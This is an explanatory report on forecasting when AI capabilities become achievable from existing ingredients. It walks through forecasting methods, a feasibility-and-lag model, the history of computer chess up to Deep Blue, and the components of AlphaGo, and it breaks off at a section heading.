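# Forecasting when AI capabilities become achievable from existing ingredients: AlphaGo and other historical cases

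## How a capability can be forecast from its ingredients

AI forecasting means predicting when machines will be able to do a specified task. The practice is about as old as the field. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes a search of the online literature from 1950 to 2012 that found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for a machine of roughly human ability.

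Forecasters often argue that an AI capability must be near because everything needed to build it already exists. They like to cite AlphaGo, a program that combined mostly known methods and in 2016 beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, years before some specialists expected it. This argument can be checked against the history of AI in chess, mathematics, driving and the reading of medical scans, where people could have made it and often did.

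A capability is something an AI system can do at a stated level, such as beating the best human Go players. The level matters because a program that loses to beginners can also play Go. A milestone is a public, datable event which shows that a system has reached the capability. Neither term requires the system to be in everyday use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review drafted largely by language models and checked by researchers, distinguishes when a capability first exists from when it is deployed in products and when it measurably affects society. The gaps can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after electricity was first adopted. A computer scientist who expects a capability in 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs until 2045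 may therefore both be right.

### The five kinds of ingredient

An ingredient is an input that a capability needs: a method, computing power, data, a feedback signal, or engineering effort and money.

The methods that matter most in the historical cases are neural networks and tree search. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that turns an input, such as a board position, into an output, such as a score for each legal move. Training sets those numbers by running the network on many examples, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, and shifting each number slightly to reduce the error. In reinforcement learning, the program acts and receives a score for the result instead of being given the desired output, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. In self-play, the program gets its scores from games against itself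 or its earlier versions.

Tree search needs no learning. The program works through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, and so on, then picks the move whose continuations look best. The number of continuations multiplies at every step, so practical programs skip most of them. Monte Carlo tree search concentrates on promising continuations and estimates their value by sampling, for instance by playing a position out many times and counting the wins.

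Computing power, or compute, is necessary to train a system and to run it. Data are the examples the system learns from. A feedback signal is information about whether an output was good, such as a game result or a proof checker's verdict. In Go the signal is automatic and always correct, whereas in medicine somebody has to find out whether the patient really had the disease. Engineering effort and money are also necessary.

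### Four ways of dating a capability

Trend extrapolation extends a measured series into the future. Its best-known success in AI is in chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives their expected score against each other. As Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) recount in *Forecasting AI Progress*, the textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward, extended the line, and correctly forecast that a machine would pass Garry Kasparov in 1997.

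Extrapolation assumes that whatever drove a trend will keep driving it. The research organisation METR tracks a "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that AI systems complete with a 50% success rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) points out that this horizon has grown exponentially alongside compute since 2019, and that compute may not keep growing as fast through 2030. Extrapolation also requires an existing trend. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that it works well for tasks machines already do passably and badly for tasks they cannot do at all. He reprints a 2016 magazine table of what AI could and could not do, which does not mention programming, mathematics or question answering.

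Expert surveys use researchers' judgement as their input. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and got 352 replies, or 21%. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. Other respondents were asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and their pooled answers gave a 50% chance within 122 years. A machine that does every task can do every job, so the second date should have been no later than the first, and it is unclear which one to plan around.

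The dates given in surveys also change over time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey paper with the same short title as the research agenda by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, lists 19 surveys going back to 1972 and reports that the dates moved later after 2016. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date for human-level machines then moved earlier, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Older predictions were no better. Armstrong and colleagues found that over a third of the dated predictions in their collection put AI 15 to 25 years ahead of the time of writing, and that experts disagreed among themselves about as widely as amateurs did. Experts tend to judge well when they get quick feedback, which they can't get on forecasts that span several decades.

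An audit lists the ingredients a capability needs, how much of each, and when that much will be available. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* does this numerically. It estimates the compute that a transformative system would require, then projects algorithmic progress, investment and hardware to estimate when supply might meet that requirement. Erdil bases his list on the human brain: about 10¹⁵ operations per second to run the system, 10²⁴ operations to train it, as much data as a person takes in while learning, and a training algorithm as good as the one evolution found. By his count, developers lack only the algorithm for most tasks. An audit's accuracy depends on its list, which nobody can check until the capability exists.

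In historical analogy, the forecaster picks a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the present one, and takes a base rate from it. Choosing the class is difficult. Armstrong and colleagues remark that forecasters rarely justify why they group their examples together, and Sarma and colleagues think historical analogies are of limited value for general AI because nothing like it has happened before.

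Forecasters mix these methods freely. An audit doesn't show how long it takes to get from the parts to a working system, so someone who cites AlphaGo to show that a capability is near uses the historical case to estimate that time.

### The ingredient argument

This reasoning predates computers. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, collected 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. Kelly (2010) quotes their remark on one of them: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" A later sociology of science paper, *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, states that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated, but adds the condition that enough investigators turn their attention to the problem.

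Written out for an AI capability, the argument runs:

1. The capability needs the ingredients on a certain list and nothing else.
2. Every ingredient on the list now exists in sufficient amount.
3. The ingredients will work together without any further discovery.
4. A competent team will try soon and will not need long.

Therefore the capability will arrive soon.

In conversation, people usually state only premise 2. Premises 1 to 3 together establish only that the capability is feasible, and the claim that it will arrive soon depends entirely on premise 4. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish between grind and insight. Grind is hard work that will reach the goal if people do enough of it, and project managers can estimate it fairly well. Insight is a new idea, and hardly anyone can predict when one will come. Premise 3 amounts to the claim that only grind remains.

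Premise 4, that somebody will try, is safer for famous targets, such as beating a Go champion, than for capabilities that few people are looking for. Clancy notes in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists like the one from 1922 prove only that simultaneous discovery can happen. Counts of whole populations of research projects put its rate at roughly 2 to 3%. If an idea has that constant chance of a second discoverer each year, the probability that nobody else publishes it within twenty years is 0.98²⁰ to 0.97²⁰, or about 67 to 54%, so many feasible ideas may go untried. Ideas that people can see are important beforehand attract far more competitors. At a 10% annual chance, which is Clancy's supposition and not a measurement, the probability of a twenty-year gap drops to 12%.

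### Feasibility date and lag

A small model makes the argument easier to test. The notation is home-made and has no standing in the literature. Let s₁, s₂, …, sₙ be the dates at which each needed ingredient became sufficient. The feasibility date F is the latest of them, and the milestone date M follows after a lag L:

F = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

M = F + L

F is thus the earliest date at which a determined team could have succeeded. The period between F and M is an overhang, in which the capability is feasible but nobody has yet built it or drawn it out of an existing system.

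Take an invented case, a program that transcribes old parish registers as accurately as a trained archivist.

| Ingredient | What the program needs | Sufficient from |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A network design suited to handwriting | 2009 |
| Feedback signal | Transcriptions that archivists have checked | 2010 |
| Computing power | A month on hardware a university can afford | 2012 |
| Effort and money | Four engineers for two years | 2012 |
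| Data | Two million transcribed pages | 2014 |

F is 2014, because the data was the last ingredient to become available. If the program matches the archivists in a public trial in 2017, L is three years. The lag is eight years if counted from the publication of the method, so a lag figure means little unless its starting point is given. A forecaster who read the method paper in 2009 and declared the problem nearly solved would have been far too early. A forecaster who made the full audit in 2014 and believed from past cases that such lags run from two to five years would have predicted success between 2016 and 2019.

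The table relies on an unstated judgement about when enough money was available. Some institution could have paid for four engineers in 2012, whether or not one chose to. It seems cleanest to count money as sufficient once a plausible backer could afford the work, and to count any delay in deciding to fund it as part of the lag.

### Where the model can go wrong

One ingredient can substitute for another. Suppose a second recipe for the parish program uses a larger network and computer-generated handwriting. It needs only 200,000 real pages, which existed by 2011, but more computing power, which became affordable in 2013. With the other dates unchanged, this recipe was feasible in 2013. The true feasibility date is the earliest across all workable recipes, so F moves to 2013 and the lag grows to four years. Erdil expects a similar substitution for general AI, with extra compute in training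 and use making up for an algorithm worse than the brain's. The forum essay *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* argues that if text runs out, developers can turn to video, then synthetic data, then more efficient training. This argument supports a forecast only to the extent that each substitute works at a price somebody will pay.

The other, worse weakness is that nobody can list an ingredient they don't know about. The plan for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, proposed that ten men could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and form abstractions. Armstrong and colleagues judge that it would have looked like the most reliable forecast of its time, because the organisers had built and programmed computers and had broken the problem into sensible parts. The organisers had no reason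 to suspect that parsing English was much harder than the mathematics computers already did, and they could not have looked up what was missing.

An audit gives too late a date if it overlooks a recipe and too early a date if it overlooks an ingredient. A forecaster who watches for only one of these errors will tend to be wrong in a consistent direction.

A method may exist in a single paper or on one laboratory's machines, but not in sufficient amount for the task. Even sufficient ingredients may never have worked in combination. The steamboat, for example, is on the 1922 list with five rival inventors. Boats were ancient and steam engines were already running, but *The Steamboat Inventors* (2022) explains that putting an engine on a boat did not make a working steamboat, because the hull, engine, transmission and propulsion had to suit one another. If ordinary engineering can solve such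 a problem, the time it takes is part of the lag. If the solution requires a new idea, that idea was also an ingredient, so the feasibility date was later than people thought.

It is much easier to judge afterwards whether a capability was achievable from existing ingredients, so the forecasts have to come from documents written before the event. For each case, this report describes which ingredients existed, in what amount and from when, who forecast what and by which method, and when the milestone came. It also considers whether what had been missing until then was an ingredient, a working combination, or only the decision to try.

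## Computer chess, where faster hardware was the missing ingredient

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, forecast that a digital computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. It took forty years. Simon (1998), in *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, recalled that they made the forecast at an operations-research meeting and published it the following year. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passage, which lists things computers had recently begun to do: one designed small electric motors, one played checkers fairly well, and several played chess at a rudimentary level. Simon and Newell based their ten-year forecast on these examples and the pace of research, without a measured series to extend to 1967.

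The method for computer chess largely existed before the hardware was fast enough. Claude Shannon outlined a chess program in 1949, and Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, writes that programs still followed his basic design half a century later. In that design, a move generator lists the legal moves, an evaluation function scores positions, and a search procedure looks ahead. Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw wrote a chess program in the late 1950s. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* credits Newell and Simon, among several independent inventors, with alpha-beta pruning, the shortcut that makes deep search practical.

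Early chess programs lacked fast enough hardware. The early computer MANIAC I executed about 10,000 instructions per second. According to *a short history of computer chess*, it took 12 minutes to look two moves ahead for each side, on a board reduced to six squares by six. The best program by the forecast's deadline was MacHack-6, which in about 1966 became the first to play as well as an average tournament player.

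### How speed becomes playing strength

Chess programmers measure lookahead in plies, where one ply is a move by one side. A program searches the tree of moves and replies to a chosen depth, then scores the positions at that depth with an evaluation function, which might simply count the pieces. It then works backward, giving each earlier position the highest score among its successors if the program is to move, or the lowest if the opponent is, because a good opponent will choose that one. The program plays the move with the best resulting score.

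Searching deeper can make up for a crude evaluation function. Counting the pieces in the current position does not reveal a trap, but if the trap would cost the program a bishop within the search depth, the program counts one bishop fewer at the end of that line and avoids the move that leads there.

A typical chess position has about 38 legal moves, so each extra ply of search multiplies the number of positions by about 38. Alpha-beta pruning lowers that factor, because once the program has found one reply that refutes a move, it can drop the move without examining the other replies. In *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) put the remaining factor at about six. Their machine, Deep Thought, examined 750,000 positions per second, or 135 million in the three minutes allowed per move in tournament play. That is enough to search 5 plies at a factor of 38, or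 about 10 at a factor of 6.

A search that stops at a fixed depth can end halfway through an exchange of pieces, so the program counts the knight it has captured and misses the recapture. Programs therefore follow captures until the position settles, a technique called quiescence search. Hsu cites an early measurement in which this was worth four extra plies but required searching only two to four times as many positions. Actually searching four plies deeper would have required up to a thousand times as many. Better algorithms, as well as faster machines, were therefore making programs stronger.

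### Thompson's experiments with Belle

Many early programmers wanted a machine that would reason about its moves as people do. Hsu and colleagues write that opinion shifted in the 1970s, when programmers noticed that a machine's rating rose almost linearly with its search depth.

Ken Thompson of Bell Labs tested this directly. He and Joe Condon had built Belle, a machine with custom chess circuitry, which by 1980 examined 160,000 positions per second, according to Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. Thompson matched copies of Belle that differed only in search depth against each other. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) summarises the results of two experiments. In the first, published in 1982, each version from 3 to 7 plies played 20 games against the version one ply deeper, and the extra ply was worth 246 Elo points on average. In the second,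 published in 1983, every version from 4 to 9 plies played every other, for 300 games in all, and the average was 217 points.

Elo ratings turn a difference D into an expected score E by the formula

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

so an advantage of 200 points means scoring about 76% of the available points.

Matches of 20 games are too short to measure the gain from deeper search well. If the deeper version scores 15 out of 20, its estimated lead is 191 rating points. Heinz's standard error formula gives a 95% interval of 56% to 94% for its true winning rate, or a lead of roughly 40 to 480 points. Pooling the matches gives a better average but does not show whether the gain shrinks as the search gets deeper. Heinz concluded that no experiment before his own had settled this.

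He therefore had the commercial program Fritz 6 play 14,650 games against itself at depths from 5 to 12 plies. The seventh ply added 169 points, the ninth 118 and the twelfth 84. The advantage of an extra ply was smaller at 9 to 12 plies than at 6 to 8, with 95% confidence. These results come from one program, and depth settings mean slightly different things in different programs. Still, they suggest that assuming a constant 200 points per ply overstates the gains at the depths where programs could beat champions.

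### From a rating to a date

With a constant gain per ply, a machine's rating R depends on its speed S, compared with a machine of known rating R₀ and speed S₀:

R = R₀ + 200 × log₆(S / S₀)

A forecaster in 1990 could have used it as follows, with the figures that Hsu and colleagues published.

1. Required rating: their article implies about 2900 for Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Deep Thought's official rating was 2552, but its recent results were worth a little over 2600, which leaves a gap of about 300 points.
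2. Required depth: 300 / 200 = 1.5 extra plies.
3. Required speed: 6^1.5 is about 15, and 15 times Deep Thought's speed is 11 million positions per second.
4. Year: from Belle in 1980 to Deep Thought in 1988, the speed of these machines doubled about every 3.6 years. At that pace a fifteenfold gain takes 14 years and arrives in 2002.

The fourth step is the weakest because speed depended on who funded the machine. Three of Deep Thought's four builders had moved to IBM, where they planned a machine with 1,000 new chips that would examine a billion positions per second. That is 1,333 times Deep Thought's speed, which translates to 4 extra plies and 800 extra rating points, for a rating of 3400. They expected it to play its first game in 1992 and to beat Kasparov "perhaps as soon as 1992".

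Alliot (1990), in *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*, translated an objection by the French commentator Pierre Nolot. Nolot argued that a machine rated 3400 would score about 24 points out of 25 against Kasparov, and asked why the Deep Thought team wrote only that it would seriously challenge him. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who led the design, replied in the same discussion that the 3400 rating was "simple minded extrapolation" and that the team had reservations about it.

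Forecasters could also extrapolate chess ratings directly, without guessing about hardware. The best program passed 2000 in 1979 and Deep Thought was rated 2552 in 1990. That is a gain of about 50 points a year, which would reach 2900 in 1997. If the trend is instead drawn to Deep Thought's 1988 performance of 2600, it reaches 2900 in 1992 or 1993. The method could identify the decade, but naming the exact year took some luck.

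If a simple chess program in 1957 used 1,000 instructions per position, which is a guess, MANIAC I could have examined ten positions per second. For that year's forecast to come true, speed would have had to double every six months for ten years, reaching 11 million positions per second by 1967.

### The forecasts and Deep Blue's win

Compute! (1990), a home-computing magazine, reported that Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery predicted a computer would be world chess champion within four years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later said that, for his book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, he had calculated a date of 1998 from the speed of special-purpose machines.

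| Forecaster | Made in | Basis | Forecast date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Recent programs and the pace of research | By 1967 | 30 years early |
| Adams | 1990 | Not stated | By 1994 | 3 years early |
| Deep Thought's builders | 1990 | Speed, depth and their own plans | Perhaps 1992 | 5 years early |
| Kurzweil | 1990 (book) | Speed of special-purpose machines | 1998 | 1 year late |

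Sceptics' forecasts were no better. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* reports that experts on a panel at a 1984 conference disagreed about whether a machine would ever beat the best human player. In January 1988 a reporter asked Kasparov whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way". Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later. By 1990 Kasparov conceded that a machine searching a billion positions per second might beat most grandmasters, but not him or his rival Anatoly Karpov, because he thought the very best players could prepare for a machine's weaknesses.

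That objection was a good one. Cray Blitz, then among the strongest programs, had lost 4–0 in 1984 to David Levy, a player of comparable strength who knew how to exploit it. IBM's new machine, Deep Blue, was level with Kasparov after four games of their first match in 1996, but Kasparov then found its weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu concluded that speed alone had not been enough.

For the rematch, the team prioritized chess knowledge over speed. They built as many evaluation terms as they could into the chip and made each term's weight adjustable in software so they could correct the machine's play between games. The 1997 machine had 480 chips and sustained 200 million positions per second, a fifth of the speed announced in 1990. It searched about 12 plies in ordinary lines and up to 40 in forcing ones. Thompson later recalled roughly calculating in the early 1980s that a machine would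 need to search 12 or 13 plies to contend for the world title.

Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. The formula above gives a machine of that speed a rating of about 3220 and an expected score of 86% against Kasparov, or roughly 5 points out of 6. Six games are too few to establish a rating, but the result fits much better with a machine only slightly stronger than Kasparov. If each extra ply added about 100 points, as in Heinz's deeper matches, the speed gain over Deep Thought was worth about 310 points and the predicted rating is 2910. This prediction agrees closely with the match result, but partly by accident, because Deep Blue also had a far better evaluation function than Deep Thought.

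The 1990 forecast also got the schedule wrong. According to Hsu's slides for *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, work on the new chip was in full swing only from 1992. The first version came out in 1995 and the second in 1997. The team underestimated the engineering time by several years, even though it had already built the strongest chess machine in the world and now had IBM's money.

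### Four decades of gradual progress

Grace (2015) writes in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* that chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating Kasparov. Backgammon programs covered a similar range in about two. She estimates that doubling a chess program's hardware adds 30 to 60 Elo points. Exponential growth in computing power therefore raised ratings at a roughly steady rate, and because human ratings span a wide range, observers had decades of warning before a program beat Kasparov.

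The later record is just as smooth. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard computers. The ratings of the best program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018, measured against a straight line, contain no jump worth ten or more years of earlier progress. The largest jump the group remarks on, in 2008, was worth four years of progress. That year the association moved some programs to much faster computers, just as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, came out. Rating lists that had kept their old hardware also jumped, so both changes probably contributed.

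The group took its data from Wikipedia without checking it. The series also leaves out Deep Blue, which ran on custom chips, so it can't be used to tell whether the machine that beat Kasparov was above trend. Deep Blue probably was above trend in raw speed, since the leading machines became about 5 times faster between 1980 and 1988 and about 270 times faster between 1988 and 1997. But their playing strength seems to have kept rising at roughly its old rate.

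### How early a win was feasible

If a better program can substitute for faster hardware, a computer might have beaten Kasparov sooner. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a 2021 forum post, tested this substitution in both directions.

The first test, from 2020, simulated running a modern program on old hardware. Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, played about 10,000 matches against slowed copies of itself and against older programs of known rating. The experimenter slowed it by limiting how many positions it could search, then used published benchmarks to work out which year's computers would have run at that speed. Stockfish 8 matched Kasparov's level at about the speed of a 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor on sale in 1994. An ordinary personal computer running Stockfish 8 could therefore have matched him three years before IBM's supercomputer did. The experimenter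 estimated the overhang at about ten years of progress in desktop hardware, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

The test simulated a 486 instead of running on a real one. The simulated machine had a gigabyte of memory. Hardly any desktop had that much in 1994, but memory seems to matter little to the result. The calendar year matched to each speed could be off by up to two years. Chains of games between copies of one program also tend to exaggerate rating differences.

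For the reverse test, the experimenter first ran Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, on a modern computer. It lost all 1,000 games to a current version of Stockfish, so the gap was too large to measure. The experimenter then compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish. The older version needed about 32 times as much computing power to play as well as the newer one, but good desktop processors had become only 8 times faster between those years. Giving the older version 8 times as much computing power raised its rating by 189 points. The whole gap between the versions was 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in the developers' own tests, so hardware accounts for 30 to 50% of the improvement and better programming for the rest. The games lasted 30 seconds or less, and the result covers only 2013 to 2021, long after Deep Blue.

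These tests show that 1994 hardware was fast enough for a program that nobody knew how to write until much later, so they don't move the feasibility date to 1994. Stockfish's developers improve it by playing new versions against old ones, so the program is partly a product of modern computing power that even a determined team in 1994 would have lacked. With the methods people had at the time, the feasibility date is probably not much before 1997, since a heavily funded team with custom chips lost in 1996 and only narrowly won a year later.

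### Why chess could be forecast

From about 1980, forecasters could measure search speed in positions per second and playing strength in Elo points, and Thompson's experiments connected the two. The search procedure could use almost any amount of extra speed without a new idea. The level programs had to reach also changed little, since human champions improve slowly. Simon and Newell had the same goal and much of the same method in 1957, but nobody had yet measured how much an extra ply of search improved play or how many plies champion-level play required.

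The two forecasts based on speed missed by one year and five years. Part of the error came from extrapolating a relation measured at search depths of 3 to 9 plies to a machine that would search 14 or 15. The relation also came from games between copies of one program, which share blind spots and cannot prepare for an opponent as Kasparov did in 1996.

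## AlphaGo: its ingredients, and the forecasts made before it

Faster hardware made chess programs steadily stronger for decades but did much less for Go programs. Two months after Deep Blue's win, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) described brute-force search as powerless against Go. A later blog post, *Notch one more for computers*, repeats the newspaper's forecast that "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". In March 2016, less than nineteen years after the article, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

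### Why chess methods failed in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives about 250 legal moves for a typical position and about 150 moves for a typical game, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. These figures imply about 10³⁶⁰ possible games of Go and 10¹²³ of chess.

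Chess programs don't search every possible game either, so the size of the tree was only part of the difficulty. Alpha-beta pruning leaves about 16 moves to try at each ply in Go, roughly the square root of 250, compared with 6 in chess. The same amount of searching that took Deep Blue 12 plies deep in chess would therefore reach about 8 plies in Go.

Scoring the positions at the end of the search was harder still. A chess program can score a position fairly well by counting pieces. In Go, counting stones is useless until the program has determined which ones the opponent can still capture, and that takes a separate search. Hsu, Deep Blue's designer, estimated in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that determining whether one group of stones can be captured can require examining between 1,000 and 1,000,000 positions. A board often holds more than ten such groups, and the fate of one can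 change the fate of its neighbours.

Programmers first tried to code this judgement by hand. *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (2025), an essay by a programmer who rebuilt one of AlphaGo's successors, describes GNU Go, which had separate modules for invasions, capturing races, openings and endings. The program sorted groups of stones into absolute categories such as "invincible", wasted moves on groups that were already safe, and was stronger than only about a quarter of casual players.

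### Tree search with random games (2006)

Monte Carlo tree search avoids the scoring problem by playing each position out to the end, where the rules say who has won. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, describe the basic procedure:

1. Follow the tree from the current position to one at its edge, preferring moves that have done well or that have had few trials.
2. From there, play random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
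3. Add the win or loss to the statistics of every position along the path, and discard the random moves.
4. Add one new position to the tree and start again.

If random games after move A end in a win 73% of the time and those after move B 54% of the time, A is probably better. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most wins rather than the one with the highest win rate, because 65,000 wins in 100,000 trials are better evidence than 7 wins in 10.

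Chess Programming Wiki's *Go* (2018) traces the use of random games in Go programs back to Bernd Brügmann in 1993. The method became strong in 2006, when the French programmer Rémi Coulom combined it with a growing search tree and named the result Monte Carlo tree search. In the same year, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a rule for dividing the random games between promising moves and moves that had been tried less often.

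Programs improved quickly. In August 2009 Fuego, which Schaeffer, Müller and others had written, beat the top professional Chou Chun-hsun on a 9-by-9 board. On the full board, professionals gave programs a handicap of extra stones at the start, which shrank over time according to the match record kept at computer-go.info. A program beat a professional with a seven-stone handicap in July 2010, and the program Zen beat Masaki Takemiya, a professional of the highest rank, with four stones in March 2012. Then progress stalled. Coulom's program Crazy Stone won with four stones in 2013 and 2014 and lost with three in March 2015.

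### Networks that predict a move (2008 to 2014)

Convolutional networks helped Go programs focus on a handful of moves, as strong human players do. Each layer of such a network slides small grids of adjustable numbers across its input, so it detects the same local pattern wherever the pattern occurs. This suits Go, where a shape usually calls for the same reply wherever it appears on the board. Researchers had applied convolutional networks to Go since the 1990s, and in 2008 Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair trained them to imitate experts. The networks of that time were small. Deep networks, which have many layers, became widely used after 2012, when one won an image recognition competition by a wide margin.

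In December 2014 two groups independently trained deep networks on large collections of expert games. Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey built one with 8 layers, which won 86% of its games against GNU Go without looking ahead. Days later Chris Maddison, Aja Huang, Sutskever and David Silver published one with 12 layers, which won 97% of its games against the same program. The 12-layer network predicted the expert's move in 55% of positions it had not seen in training.

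AlphaGo's policy network, which outputs a probability for every legal move, came directly out of this second project. Maddison, Huang, Sutskever and Silver all co-wrote the AlphaGo paper. The team trained the network on about 30 million positions from 160,000 games that strong amateurs had played on the KGS online server. It predicted 57% of the moves, compared with 44.4% for the best network from any other group and about 55% for the team's own 2014 network.

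### Self-play and the value network (2015)

Imitation teaches a network to move like a strong amateur, which is different from winning. Silver and colleagues therefore made a copy of the policy network play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game they adjusted its numbers ρ according to the rule

Δρ ∝ z × ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

where p(a|s) is the probability the network gave to the move a that it played in position s, and z is +1 if it won the game and −1 if it lost. Every move in a won game becomes a little more likely, and every move in a lost game a little less. Good moves in lost games suffer too, but over 1.28 million games such errors largely cancel out. This learning rule dates from 1992.

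The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Playing without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which simulated 100,000 games per move. The best earlier network had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

The rise from 11% to 85% overstates what self-play contributed. In a separate tournament, the original policy network, trained only on human games, won 55% of its games against Pachi running 400,000 simulations per move. Better imitation therefore accounts for much of the gain. AlphaGo used the original network to choose which moves to search because it worked better there than the network improved by self-play. The team guessed that people consider a varied set of good moves, while self-play had concentrated the network on a single one.

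The team used games generated by the improved network to train a value network, which estimates from a position who will win. This was the evaluation function that Go programs had always lacked. A first attempt with human games failed. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to judge positions. Its error was 0.19 on positions from its training set and 0.37 on new ones. The team then produced 30 million self-play games and took a single position from each, which brought the errors to 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones. A single evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as playing the position out many times with the improved policy network, and it used a 15,000th of the computation.

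All of this ran on graphics processors (GPUs), chips designed for drawing images that also do a neural network's arithmetic quickly. The team used 50 GPUs for three weeks to train the policy network, one day for self-play and one week for the value network, a total of 1,450 GPU-days. Generating the 30 million games would add about 200 GPU-days, assuming 200 moves per game and the policy network's 3 milliseconds per move.

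### How AlphaGo joined the networks to the search

At each step down the tree, AlphaGo follows the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u ∝ P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the simulations that included the move, P is the probability from the policy network, and N is the number of visits so far. Suppose the constant of proportionality is 1. A move with Q = 0.50, P = 0.40 and 99 visits scores 0.504. A less obvious move with Q = 0.48, P = 0.10 and a single visit scores 0.53, so the program examines it next. The bonus shrinks with every visit, so eventually the program keeps choosing only moves with good results.

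When the search reaches a position s at the edge of the tree, the program evaluates it in two ways and mixes them:

V = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z

Here v is the value network's estimate and z is the result of one quick game played out from s. The team set λ to 0.5, which weights them equally.

The two kinds of evaluation ran at very different speeds. In the quick games, a small, crude move predictor picked each move in 2 microseconds, while the policy network took 1,500 times as long. The team wrote the search so that ordinary processors played out games while the GPUs evaluated positions, and neither had to wait for the other.

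Almost every part of AlphaGo had a precedent. In 2007 Coulom had used learned move predictions to narrow a tree search, and Sylvain Gelly and Silver had used a learned value function to supply the search's starting estimates, though both relied on simple weighted sums of features. A neural network had learned to evaluate backgammon positions by self-play in the early 1990s, and other networks had played weakly on small Go boards. *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* treats AlphaGo as one round of a familiar cycle in which programmers improve the search, then the learned judgement that guides it, but adds that this looks obvious only in hindsight. When rebuilding the later program, the essay's author was most surprised by how much work went into debugging tools.

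The new parts were a value network that worked on the full board, the method of generating its training data, and the parallel search that combined it with the other components. Brundage's essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published just before the match with Lee, gives much the same list of the paper's claimed contributions.

### What each part contributed

The team measured how much the parts contributed by removing them. Each version in the table had five seconds per move on one machine with 48 CPUs and up to 8 GPUs.

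| Version | Elo rating | Below the full program |
|---|---|---|
| Full program | 2890 | |
| Without the value network | 2416 | 474 |
| Without quick games | 2177 | 713 |
| Without the policy network | 2077 | 813 |
| Search with the value network only | 1655 | 1,235 |
| Policy network only, no search | 1517 | 1,373 |
| Search with quick games only | 1457 | 1,433 |

On the same scale Crazy Stone had 1929, Zen 1888 and Pachi 1298. The full program won 494 of 495 games against other programs.

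The bottom row is a version of Monte Carlo tree search much like the one in older programs, and it was 472 points weaker than Crazy Stone. AlphaGo's advantage came from having both networks. Removing the value network, the newest part, weakened the program least, but the version without it probably could not have beaten a professional. The team fixed the scale by giving the European champion Fan Hui his human rating of 2908. Against him, the version without the value network, rated 2416, would be expected to score about 6%. The full program would be expected to score 47% on one machine and 79% on the many machines DeepMind used for the match.

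These figures call for some caution. How much a component adds depends on what else is in the program. For example, the value network added 474 points to a program with the policy network and 620 to one without it. Ratings from games between related programs also tend to exaggerate differences, as the chess experiments showed. The link to human strength is based on only ten games against one man.

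### Other teams on the same path

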